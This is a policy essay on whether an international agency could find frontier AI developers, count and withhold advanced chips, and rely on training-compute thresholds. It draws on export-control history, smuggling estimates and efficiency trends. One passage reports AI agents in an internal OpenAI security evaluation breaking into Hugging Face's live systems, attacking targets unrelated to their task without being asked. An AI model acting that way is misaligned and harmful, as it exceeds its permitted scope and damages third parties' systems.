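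A state laboratory that publishes and releases nothing poses the opposite difficulty, since it may have trained a very large model from scratch. Epoch finds models through academic papers, press releases, online news, leaderboards and popular downloads, so it would miss such a laboratory. An agency would have to look for the laboratory's chips, buildings and electricity use instead, but a training run could be hidden in a data centre that is already well known. Epoch estimates that the data centre Amazon runs for Anthropic at New Carlisle has as much computing power as 700,000 H100s. The 30,000 H100s that could reach 10^26 operations in three months would be roughly 4% of that. Satellite images can show a site of this size, but they can't show whether a government is using part of it for something else.

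Defenders of the premise can reply that a project at the very front would be harder to hide because it would need far more chips and many scarce specialists. This is plausible for a government that wants to overtake the leaders, but less reassuring about one that wants only a particular military or intelligence capability and would accept being a year or two behind.

The remaining case is a strong model that its developer uses only for its own work. This has already happened. On 4 December 2026 Anthropic published data on its models going back to 2023, and 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) identified three unreleased internal models, from August, September and November. The November model scored well above Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest released model. About two weeks earlier, OpenAI had disclosed results for an unreleased November model of its own. Kaplan (2026) remarks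 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that laboratories rarely share this kind of data.

Anthropic and OpenAI are already well known, and their internal models do not change the number of developers. But these models do mean that outsiders may know who the developers are without knowing what they have built. Anthropic chose when to release its results for the August model, and did so more than three months later. Epoch's 2025 forecast had assumed that the largest models at any given time would probably be public knowledge, but that assumption is now less reliable.

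A model can affect systems outside the company before it is released. According to PyTorchKR, AI agents broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, during one of OpenAI's internal cyber-security evaluations in 2026. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that nobody had asked the agents to attack these targets, which were unrelated to their task. A rule that applies only when a developer releases a model would not yet have applied to these agents.

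Outsiders also misjudge the training compute of models they know about. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in December 2026 that people generally overestimate the compute behind the company's models. Most of the Claude models it released that year took less than 10^26 operations to train, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Epoch had estimated 1.5 × 10^26 operations for Claude Opus 4, a 2025 model, but thought the true figure was probably between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26, so it could not tell whether the model exceeded 10^26. When a developer discloses too little for a direct calculation, Epoch often infers the compute from benchmark scores. In its own tests, these estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

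An agency with the legal power to ask for the figures should do much better than a research institute working from leaderboards. Some evidence of what such access can achieve comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR, an independent evaluator, saw a good deal of confidential material and was free to publish its overall conclusions about risk. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help competitors, so readers have to take METR's judgement largely on trust. Governments might accept that from an evaluator they had chosen themselves, but China seems less likely to accept it from an American one.

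Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* acknowledges that the world cannot see what happens inside AI labs. It proposes publishing how much AI research is done by AI systems, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its compute. These figures would be more useful to an inspector than a list of released models, provided someone outside the company could check them.

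### Who writes the rules when the leaders are few

Even if only a few companies lead, it doesn't follow that they should set the terms for everyone else. Amodei's essay suggested that frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government help where laws were an obstacle. The day after it appeared, Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, called this a cartel in Cohere's *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?*. He agrees that AI needs guardrails but disputes who should write them. Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, quote his complaint that the standards would come from "a handful of the most powerful labs based in one country".

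Gomez gives two precedents. In 1975 the US Securities and Exchange Commission recognised three firms as official bond raters, and never published the criteria by which others could qualify. Twenty-five years later there were still only three, and they went on to give top ratings to the subprime mortgage securities that helped cause a financial crisis. In 1985 European carmakers won an exemption from competition law by arguing that modern cars were complex and safety-critical, so manufacturers had to control who sold and serviced them.

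The rating agencies are the more instructive case because the regulator itself kept their number small. An AI agency could do the same if only today's leading developers could afford to meet its licence conditions. Frontier developers would then remain few, but the agency itself would have made the premise true. Hausenloy and colleagues intend this kind of concentration, since they proposed a single joint laboratory, but it would be a serious side effect for an agency meant to license and inspect a competitive industry.

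Gomez has a commercial interest here, since Cohere sells AI models and is not among the leaders, but the leaders have commercial interests too. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, doubts that the industry should regulate itself, and points out that Anthropic was ahead when its chief executive proposed slowing the race.

The best reply to Gomez is that a small group makes an early agreement possible. Four companies that rarely agree took nine hours to endorse a common direction, and 60 developers in a dozen countries might take much longer. Amodei's plan begins with a commitment that Anthropic can make alone, then brings in other companies in democracies, and eventually other governments, including authoritarian ones. On this view, the small group is only the first to sign. Waiting for everyone to join could mean having no rules during the years when they would do the most good.

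This is a good argument for starting with a few companies, but September's events support it only partly. Endorsing a direction is far easier than agreeing on a rule, and Berkowitz noted at the time that the companies had yet to settle what "slow" or "oversight" would mean. A small group can also move quickly because it leaves out developers whose cooperation it will later need. If the concern is a fixed level of danger, those developers include Zhipu, Huawei and perhaps companies that nobody had thought of. A developer that had no say in a rule can use that as an excuse to ignore it, and its government has a reason to take the developer's side. An early agreement could answer much of Gomez's objection if governments wrote the standards and published the terms on which others could join, which the Securities and Exchange Commission failed to do in 1975.

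## Can advanced chips be counted and withheld?

A list of known developers will probably miss some, so an agency would also have to look for the hardware that an unknown developer needs. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes the fullest case that this would work. Its 19 authors include Belfield, Brundage and Trager, who have proposed or discussed an agency.

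### Four properties of computing power

Sastry and colleagues argue that compute is easier to govern than the other ingredients of AI because it has four properties. It is detectable, since a large training run needs thousands of chips in a building that draws a lot of power. It is excludable, because whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it, if necessary by unplugging it. It is quantifiable, because inspectors can count chips and measure their speed, memory and connections. Finally, a few companies dominate several steps of its production.

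Data and algorithms are harder to control than chips. Once someone publishes an algorithm, anyone can copy it for almost nothing, and the US government tried and failed to restrict the RSA encryption method in the 1970s. Talented researchers are also essential, but nobody can measure talent well, and civil liberties rightly limit how far a government can control where people work and what they think about.

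Two of the four properties, detectability and excludability, are narrower than they sound. A cluster of 30,000 chips is easy to detect, but a single server is about as conspicuous as a refrigerator. Excludability gives power to whoever holds the chip. An agency can withhold chips by getting sellers to refuse a sale, but after a sale it needs the buyer's cooperation or a technical control built into the chip.

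### From the lithography machine to the data centre

The supply chain begins with lithography machines, which use light to print circuit patterns onto silicon discs called wafers. ASML is the only company that makes machines using extreme ultraviolet light. They took decades and billions of dollars to develop, so a rival is unlikely to appear suddenly. These machines are few and very large, and an agency could keep a list of every one, with its owner and location. From that list it could estimate how many advanced chips the world can make, but not who ends up with them. The estimate would miss chips made on older machines, which may be workable but much less efficient substitutes.

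The next stage is fabrication, where TSMC had about 90% of the contract market for advanced chips in 2020 and Samsung had the rest. A factory records how many wafers it has processed, for which customer and to which design, so an agency with access to those records could estimate the number of AI chips before any were shipped. But the customer may be ordering for somebody else, so US rules already use the factory as a checkpoint. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a manufacturer has to presume that an advanced chip is a restricted data-centre chip, and has few ways to rebut this if the US government has not approved the designer.

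An AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit in the same package as the processor and supply data fast enough to keep it working. Nearly all of it is made by SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States. An agency could therefore check chip designers' reports against memory shipments. If the memory makers had shipped enough stacks for a million processors and the designers reported only 800,000, the companies would have to explain the difference.

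Chip designers know who first buys each chip. Nvidia had over 90% of the market for data-centre graphics processors when Sastry and colleagues wrote, but that figure leaves out chips that technology companies design for themselves, such as Google's TPUs, which Broadcom helps produce. *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* reports that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, with as much computing power as 2 million H100s. An agency would now need sales records from several designers, which is still manageable.

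Finally, the chips go into data centres, whose power lines and cooling equipment are visible in satellite images. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 140 data centres worldwide had a capacity above 100 megawatts in 2023, few enough for inspectors to visit them all. But most data centres also do ordinary computing, so inspectors can't tell how many AI chips are inside from the building's size and electricity bill.

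Advanced chips are hardest to track between the designer and the data centre. A handful of factories make them, but server makers, distributors, resellers and cloud companies in many countries then handle them. An agency's count would therefore be most accurate at the factory and less accurate after each sale. Belfield's plan tries to address this by giving every advanced chip a unique identity in a registry, recording each change of owner and auditing chips at random.

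### Four years of US export controls

Since October 2022 the United States has tried to withhold advanced chips from China, the closest the world has come to testing this premise. The test is imperfect because the effort has come mostly from one government, against a country that never accepted the rules. Under an agency, more borders would have a member state on each side. The agency would also threaten to withhold chips to get states to accept inspection, whereas the US has aimed to limit what Chinese companies can develop.

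The first rules restricted chips that exceeded limits on both computing speed and the rate at which chips exchange data. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, whose slower connections made them legal to sell. The policy analyst Gregory Allen told a committee of the US House of Representatives that China bought an enormous number of them in the year before the government closed this gap in October 2023. Nvidia's total disclosed sales to China in that year exceeded $9 billion. The company then designed the H20, which was much slower at arithmetic but had plenty of fast memory, which made it good at running already trained models. China imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s before the United States began to require a licence for them in April 2025.

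An agency's own limits would have the same problem, because a chip has several measurable qualities and a designer can reduce the one that a rule restricts while keeping the others. The usual unit is the H100-equivalent, which ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* defines as a chip's peak speed with 8-bit numbers divided by that of an H100. By this measure, all those H20s were worth only about 220,000 H100s, which understates their value for inference. The gap between computing capacity and inference capacity is growing across the industry. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* reports that the world's computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, while its capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold.

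In January 2025, in its last days in office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have sorted all countries into tiers for chip licences and controlled the export of some model weights. No other rule came closer to what Belfield had proposed a few months before, although the US would have sorted the countries itself, without an international agency. Chip companies and US allies protested, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, but it did not formally withdraw the rule until November 2026. In between, it was unclear whether the overseas subsidiaries of Chinese companies needed licences, and Quartz (2026) reported questions about whether some had taken advantage of the uncertainty to buy Nvidia's latest chips. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the controls, clarified in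 May 2026 that these subsidiaries had needed licences since 2023.

The United States also lifted its H20 restriction in July 2025, three months after imposing it, but China then restricted H20 imports itself. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a version of the H100 with more memory. Under a January 2026 rule, officials review applications case by case instead of presuming refusal. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, the conditions include independent testing in the United States, proof that American buyers have enough chips, and checks on customers and remote users. The United States also suspended a rule on the affiliates of restricted companies for a year from November 2025, and in return China suspended new controls on rare earths, according to another law firm, Squire Patton Boggs.

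Each of these changes may have had a good reason, but together they make chip controls a poor model for an agency's penalty. A state deciding whether to admit inspectors would want to know that it would lose access to chips if it refused and regain access if it complied. In China's experience, access depends on trade negotiations and on who is US president. That gives China a reason to develop its own chips, whatever the current rule allows.

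### Renting chips abroad

For most of this period, a Chinese company that could not import a chip could legally rent one in another country over the internet. At a Senate hearing in December 2026, the committee's chairman cited reports that Chinese developers were using American chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to speed up their work (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). That November, BIS (2026) had announced a rule on remote access, which it said was meant to prevent companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the existing restrictions.

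The rule took effect on 19 November 2026. An exporter now needs a licence for advanced chips if it knows they will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China. Morrison Foerster explains that "significant" means more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works with. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is around 760 H100s. That many chips would need more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations, so the rule covers customers far smaller than a frontier developer.

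Data centres that already served such customers have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because BIS was worried about diversion through those countries. Some American companies are exempt from this requirement.

Renting chips fits the idea of excludability better than selling them, because the operator keeps the chips and can cut off a customer at any time. The first results support this. The Information's *China's Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips* reports that Moonshot, the Beijing developer of the Kimi models, dropped a deal for chips in an Indonesian data centre in the same week that the United States announced the rule. Nobody had to find or recover any chips. An agency that wanted lasting influence over a developer might therefore prefer that the developer rent chips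 under agreed conditions, since the agency can take away access only while the developer still has it.

But the operator has to know who its customers really are. ChinaTalk argues that the US government lacks this information and needs a way to identify customers even to enforce its existing policies.

### How many chips got through

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central figure would be about a third of all the computing power in China and 3% of the world's. It excludes chips that Chinese companies rented abroad.

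Epoch AI reached this figure by blending the distributions from two methods. The first started with the chips that prosecutors and journalists had described as diverted or missing, nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI reduced this number to allow for false or exaggerated allegations and for chips that never reached China, then increased it to allow for undetected smuggling. Its central assumption was that a quarter of diversion is detected, partly because detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud are similar. This gave a median of 530,000. The second method multiplied the number of sellers on the Chinese market, assumed to be between 38 and 150 in 2024, by the number of chips each might sell in a year, and added an allowance for chips that bypass such sellers. This gave 700,000.

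The two results are close, but this is only slightly reassuring because their ranges are so wide that they could hardly have disagreed. Two other estimates are somewhat lower. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, produced one for 2024, and an analyst at ChinaTalk extended it to 2025. The table gives the estimates in H100-equivalents, with 90% ranges in brackets.

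| | 2024 | 2025 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | – | – |
| ChinaTalk | Uses the CNAS figure | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

These three figures are not independent, because Epoch AI also took part of its second method from CNAS. Epoch AI's total is higher largely because it assumes that smugglers moved more of the newest chips.

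Two cases make up about nine-tenths of the chips on Epoch AI's list of allegations. In one, US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers. The other concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company. Press reports suggested that it had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia had counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Comparing records with a physical count, as the IAEA does with nuclear material, exposed a gap of 50,000 chips but not where they were. Epoch AI assumes in its lowest estimate that none of them went to China.

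Customs records offer a separate check. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Trade statistics often disagree for innocent reasons, such as goods passing through a third country, so the gap is a reason to investigate but proves little by itself. An agency with both countries as members could ask each for the underlying records, which would be an advantage over export controls run from Washington.

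On 3 December 2026, Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) reports that this was the first time he had acknowledged the smuggling of Nvidia's advanced chips to China. He blamed a global supply chain with many tiers (Cirrone, 2026, *Huang believes computers with Nvidia chips are being smuggled into China*) and maintained that Nvidia had complied with the controls (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*).

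In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang*, Huang (2026) added that Nvidia had developed a tool called Fleet Intelligence to help detect smuggling, but that "no company alone can stop smuggling". He had not believed that Megaspeed was diverting chips, and Nvidia was still investigating. The testimony is good evidence that the problem exists, since Huang had every reason to deny it, but it contains no estimate of the scale. His remark about companies also slightly strengthens the case for an agency, because no one is currently responsible for combining what Nvidia knows about its sales and buyers with what customs services know about cross-border shipments.

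### Did the controls work?

Critics can point out that if Epoch AI's central estimate is right, China obtained about half as much computing power from smugglers as from legal imports and its own factories combined. In November 2026 Bloomberg reported on documents that appeared to show Moonshot renting 32 servers inside China with Nvidia's very recent B300 chips, which are banned there. Moonshot disputes the documents, according to *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* (Stan, 2026). At the usual eight chips per server, this would be a small cluster of 256 chips, or very roughly 640 H100-equivalents, but the controls were supposed to keep all such chips out.

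The controls also encourage substitutes, a risk that Sastry and colleagues listed in 2024. Huawei now has a data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia that uses its own Ascend chips, and China's restriction on H20 imports probably brought Huawei some customers. If this continues, threatening to withhold American chips will become less effective.

However, China has obtained few chips by American standards. Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including China's own chips, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. Horinger, one of China's largest AI data centres, has only 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee. US officials estimated that Huawei could make no more than about 200,000 advanced AI chips in 2025. Controls on chipmaking equipment raise the cost of producing more, and the software for Chinese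 chips is less reliable than Nvidia's, so Epoch AI expects Chinese developers to keep preferring Western chips for at least a few years when they can get them. Smuggled chips can also cost one and a half to two times the original price, which few people would pay if they could legally buy a good substitute.

Moonshot's expectations are perhaps the most direct evidence that access to chips matters. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) reported, citing unnamed sources, that the company expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it entirely loses access to Nvidia chips abroad. The people making this forecast have an interest in the policy, and Moonshot might find other chips or better methods. But the forecast fits with the company's decision, made within days, to abandon the Indonesian deal even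 though doing so was a real setback.

None of this evidence isolates the effect of the controls. American companies would probably have outspent Chinese ones anyway, and nobody knows how many chips China would have bought without restrictions. But the evidence is good enough to show that the controls have had some effect and that they have not kept China from getting advanced chips. They seem to have made computing power in China scarcer and more expensive, and to have slowed some developers down.

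Delaying each of a rival's models by six months or a year helps a government stay ahead. The delay is also a meaningful penalty that could persuade a state to accept inspections, though China might resent an agency that began by withholding chips from it. But an agency that wants to prevent any undeclared training run above 10^26 operations needs far tighter control. Such a run needs 30,000 H100s, less than 5% of the chips that Epoch AI thinks smugglers brought into China. Controls could stop 95% of the smuggling and still let through enough chips for one run, if a single developer collected them all.

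### Large sites and old chips

Even with perfect border controls, an agency would still have to deal with the chips already in place, and their number is growing quickly. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (You) reports that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Total installed computing power has grown even faster, by about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, though Li's figure for the latest year is lower.

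Much of this growth is easy to see. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that Colossus 2, the largest AI data centre then operating, had 946 megawatts of power for its computing equipment, nearly as much as a large nuclear reactor produces. Nobody could hide the construction of a site that size from satellites or the electricity company.

A training run of only 10^26 operations on 30,000 H100s would draw about 40 megawatts, including servers and cooling, well below the 100-megawatt class that Sastry and colleagues considered. Newer chips do more work per watt, so the same run will need a smaller data center every year.

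A group of 30,000 H100-equivalents is also becoming a smaller share of the world's computing power. If 660,000 H100-equivalents were 3% of the total at the end of 2025, the whole stock was about 22 million, and 30,000 was about 0.14% of it. If the stock keeps growing 2.6-fold a year, that share will fall to about 0.05% by the end of 2026 and 0.02% by the end of 2027. By then, inspectors would have to account for the world's chips with an error below 0.02% to be sure that no such group was missing.

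An agency with a complete registry could detect even a small share of missing chips by choosing chips at random and asking their owners to produce them. If the stock consisted of 22 million H100s and 30,000 had vanished, a sample of about 2,200 would have a 95% chance of including at least one of the missing chips. If only one chip in 5,000 were missing, the same chance would require about 15,000 checks, which is a lot of work but plausible for an international agency. However, chips also go missing for innocent reasons. They fail, and owners scrap them, sell them for parts or lose the paperwork. If only 1% of registered chips had disappeared this way, the sample of 2,200 would turn up, on average, about 22 chips missing for innocent reasons and 3 missing for suspicious ones, and inspectors would have to tell them apart.

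Older chips make this harder. A registry that began in 2027 could record each new chip as it left the factory, but it would rely on owners to declare chips sold before then, including those resold several times or smuggled. Belfield's point about stockpiles going out of date holds for a country trying to keep up with the leaders. But old chips can still do a fixed amount of training as well as they ever did, though they use more electricity than newer ones. If none wore out, the chips sold by the end of 2025 would provide only about 15% of the world's computing power two years later, but they could still carry out more than 700 training runs of 10^26 operations at once.

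Developers normally keep a training run in one place because the chips have to exchange data constantly, but better methods of spreading a run over several sites would let someone divide those 40 megawatts among ten unremarkable buildings. The November 2026 rule covers this case by adding up the computing power of data centres that operate as one system, although a regulator can only include the sites it knows about.

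## Does training compute still show how capable a model is?

Missing chips matter most if a small number of them can train a dangerous model. A threshold of 10^26 operations is based on the assumption that dangerous capabilities take more compute than a small number of chips can supply. That assumption was reasonable when regulators adopted it, but it gets less accurate every year as developers find training methods that need less compute.

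### The case for counting operations

Regulators could know the size of a run in advance, and they could also point to research that tied compute to performance. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), a paper from OpenAI, measured how well models of different sizes predicted text. It used the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gave to the token that came next, averaged over a long text. A lower loss means better predictions. The loss fell smoothly as training compute grew, and few other numbers available before training predict anything so smoothly. The loss was proportional to C^−0.05, where C is training compute, so each tenfold increase in compute cut it by about 11%.

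A scaling law describes one training recipe, and a better recipe produces a better model with the same compute. DeepMind demonstrated this in 2022 with Chinchilla, which used about as much compute as its earlier model Gopher but had a quarter as many weights and was trained on almost five times as much text. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, Gopher scores 104 and Chinchilla 111, according to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. For comparison, GPT-4 scores 126 and GPT-5 scores 150.

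*The Governance Misspecification Problem*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, describes how a measurable stand-in can drift away from the purpose of a rule. Its example is a 1992 US law on home recording. Congress expected everyone to buy digital tape recorders, so it wrote detailed rules for them and exempted computer hard drives. When MP3 players arrived, a court found that the law did not cover them, because they copied music from hard drives. The article also defends imperfect stand-ins. A speed limit of 55 miles an hour catches some safe drivers and misses some dangerous ones, but it is much easier for drivers and police to apply than an instruction to drive safely. A compute threshold has the same advantage, as long as the errors stay small.

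### How quickly a threshold goes out of date

Suppose a capability takes C operations to train today, and better methods cut the requirement by a factor of g every year. After t years, the same capability takes C / g^t operations.

The 2023 paper on international institutions by Lewis Ho and colleagues cited a tenfold fall every two years, which makes g about 3.2. A more recent estimate puts g at about 6. The table applies both rates to a capability that initially takes 10^26 operations. It assumes each H100 performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second for 90 days, or 3.1 × 10^21 in total.

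| Years later | Operations, g = 3 | H100s needed, g = 3 | Operations, g = 6 | H100s needed, g = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 32,000 | 10^26 | 32,000 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 11,000 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 5,400 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 3,600 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 890 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 1,200 | 4.6 × 10^23 | 150 |

At the faster rate, a project that fills a large data centre would, three years later, fit in about 19 servers and draw roughly 200 kilowatts, about as much as a large supermarket. If chips rent for $2 an hour, the cost would fall from $139 million to about $640,000. At the slower rate, the same reduction would take just under five years.

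A fixed threshold therefore lets through stronger models every year. At g = 6, a developer who stays just below 10^26 operations after three years can build a model that would have taken 2 × 10^28 with the original methods. The leaders' budgets also grow, so more models cross the threshold. A regulator could see its register grow and believe that the rule was working, even as increasingly dangerous models stayed below the threshold.

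The calculation makes several assumptions, some of which exaggerate the problem. It treats the yearly gain as constant and the same for small and large runs. It assumes the latecomer has the leaders' methods and data, although companies keep much of both secret. It also counts one successful run and none of the failed experiments that usually come first. But it leaves out better hardware. The latecomer would probably use newer chips, so the number of chips needed would fall faster than the number of operations.

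### Where the sixfold estimate comes from

The higher rate comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, by Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025). (This is Anson Ho of Epoch AI, not Lewis Ho.) They first put 179 models on a common scale, using 1,324 scores from 38 benchmarks. Models released years apart are otherwise hard to compare, because old models get nearly everything wrong on new tests and new models get nearly everything right on old ones. The method assumes a model's score on a benchmark rises along an S-shaped curve as its capability passes the benchmark's difficulty. Overlapping tests then connect the oldest models to the newest.

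They related capability to training compute with the equation

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

where k is how much a model gains from extra compute and b is the quality of the training methods. To estimate k, they looked at families of models that a developer had trained with the same recipe at different sizes. Only three families had enough data, all of them versions of Meta's Llama, with four models in each. The average k was 0.168. On this scale, ten times as much compute adds 0.39 units, the difference between GPT-4o and o1-mini.

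Fixing k made it possible to calculate b for every model. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6. Capability at the frontier rose by about 0.55 units a year, so better methods accounted for slightly more than half of the progress and extra compute for the rest.

The estimate depends heavily on k, which differs across the three Llama families. The first two imply yearly gains of 5 and 4 times, while Llama 3.1 implies 20. The paper's full range is 1 to 50. At 1, a threshold would never go out of date. At 50, after three years, a single H100 could match a 10^26 FLOP training run in under a month. Anson Ho and colleagues also tracked the models with the best methods, whatever their capability, and got about 9 instead of 6. Six is a sensible central figure, but an agency that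 wrote it into a treaty would be relying on data from twelve models made by one company.

Comparing individual models gives a rough check. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 operations to train in 2023, by Belfield's figure. Microsoft's Phi-4, released 21 months later, has 14 billion weights and was trained on about 10 trillion tokens, which implies roughly 8 × 10^23 operations. It scores 131 on Epoch AI's index to GPT-4's 126, with a twenty-fourth of the compute. At that rate, the compute needed for a given score falls a little over sixfold a year. However, the margins of error on the two scores overlap, and Microsoft trained Phi-4 partly on text generated by GPT-4-class models, in effect reusing part of the earlier model's training. Anson Ho and colleagues left such models out of their calculation for this reason.

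### The price of running a model

The cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen even faster, and this trend is easily mistaken for the same thing. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, found that this cost had fallen 13-fold a year. They compared the cheapest models that could reach each score at different dates, on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games of skill. In January 2025, an OpenAI reasoning model could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, another OpenAI model could do so for 0.04 cents a question.

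The price of using a finished model doesn't belong in the formula for training compute. That price falls with cheaper chips and competition between sellers, as well as with better methods. A developer can also lower it by spending more on training. A small model trained for longer than would normally be worthwhile may match a larger one and cost much less to run.

Roodman and Bye also found that the price of a given level of performance falls at a rate of 75-fold a year when that level is new, perhaps because the first company to reach it can charge a premium, and at 4.7-fold a year two years later. Prices fall faster for mathematics than for games. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), the full report behind these figures, gives the average as a 47% drop every quarter since 2023.

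Falling prices still matter to an agency because the cost of running a model, possibly many times, can be an obstacle to misusing it. At the average rate of decline, a task that costs $10,000 would cost about $60 two years later.

### DeepSeek's training cost

Much of the public first heard about training efficiency in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1. The month before, DeepSeek had reported that the final training of V3, the model on which R1 was built, took 2.788 million hours on H800 chips. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, that cost $5.6 million. American companies were spending many times as much, and their share prices fell sharply.

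In *Unleashing AI for Peace*, an article about weapons of mass destruction, Pan and Cheng (2025) concluded that the assumption that only billion-dollar companies with large stocks of hardware could train frontier models "simply no longer holds true", and that an approach based on nuclear safeguards was no longer sufficient.

DeepSeek's cost figures for V3 cover one successful run, and DeepSeek acknowledged in its report that they exclude earlier research and experiments. They also assume that the company rented its chips. Buying the 2,048 H800s it used would have cost about $60 million at $30,000 each, before researchers' salaries. A newcomer with $5.6 million could not have produced V3 unless it already knew everything DeepSeek had learned while developing it.

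The gain was also roughly in line with earlier progress. V3 uses 37 billion of its weights for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so its training took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a sixth of GPT-4's total. If the compute needed for a given capability fell threefold each year (g = 3), matching GPT-4's March 2023 capability would have taken 2.9 × 10^24 operations by December 2024. V3 was the better model (an updated version scored 137 against GPT-4's 126), so the true rate was higher than 3, which is compatible with an estimate of 6.

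DeepSeek showed that about 2,000 chips, in a country under export controls, could train a model better than the world's best from less than two years earlier. The training run would have crossed the limit of 10^24 operations that Hausenloy and colleagues suggested, but it stayed well below 10^25. The chips DeepSeek used, H800s, were legal under the first US export rule, so neither that rule nor a compute limit of 10^25 or 10^26 would have caught the project.

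Pan and Cheng make a stronger point about what happened after training. DeepSeek published the weights, so users no longer needed a training budget.

### Claude models below 10^26

Anthropic's disclosure that most of its 2026 models stayed below 10^26 makes it harder to argue that leading developers will always need enormous training runs. Defenders of thresholds could reasonably make that argument when the counterexample was DeepSeek, which was a follower. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) attributes the disclosure to Kaplan, the company's chief science officer. Some of the models below 10^26 had advanced the frontier. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), posted on the forum LessWrong, points out that many had used considerably less than 10^26 and that the figures include the later stages of training.

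The disclosure is more striking because Kaplan and McCandlish, who gave the same figure on the same day, are the first two names on the 2020 paper on scaling laws. McCandlish now thinks compute is a less accurate guide to progress than outsiders assume, because so many recent gains have come from better algorithms. He warned that relying only on a threshold of 10^26 could miss quite capable models. According to IT之家, he said this reliance had already left the break-in at Hugging Face outside the rules.

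Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, noted that the word "most" means the statement would still be true if Anthropic's strongest models had used more than 10^26. He guesses that the first version of Claude Fable 5 took about 3 × 10^26, and that methods developed since then would let Anthropic build an equally capable model with a third of that. If he is right, the threshold still covers the best models when they first appear, but one round of improvements is enough to bring an equally capable model down to it. Outsiders can't check any of this because Anthropic has not published the compute for each model.

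Counting operations is also less exact than it seems. Newer chips can calculate with 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones, which lets them do more operations per second but makes each one less precise. Nesov's estimates depend on whether Anthropic used 8-bit or 16-bit operations, and a total of 10^26 operations counts both equally.

Anthropic has some commercial reason to present itself as efficient, but the admission also works against its interests. McCandlish said that revealing the figures would help competitors, and that a lower threshold would probably affect Anthropic more than most developers because it gets more out of each operation.

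### A sudden fall in loss

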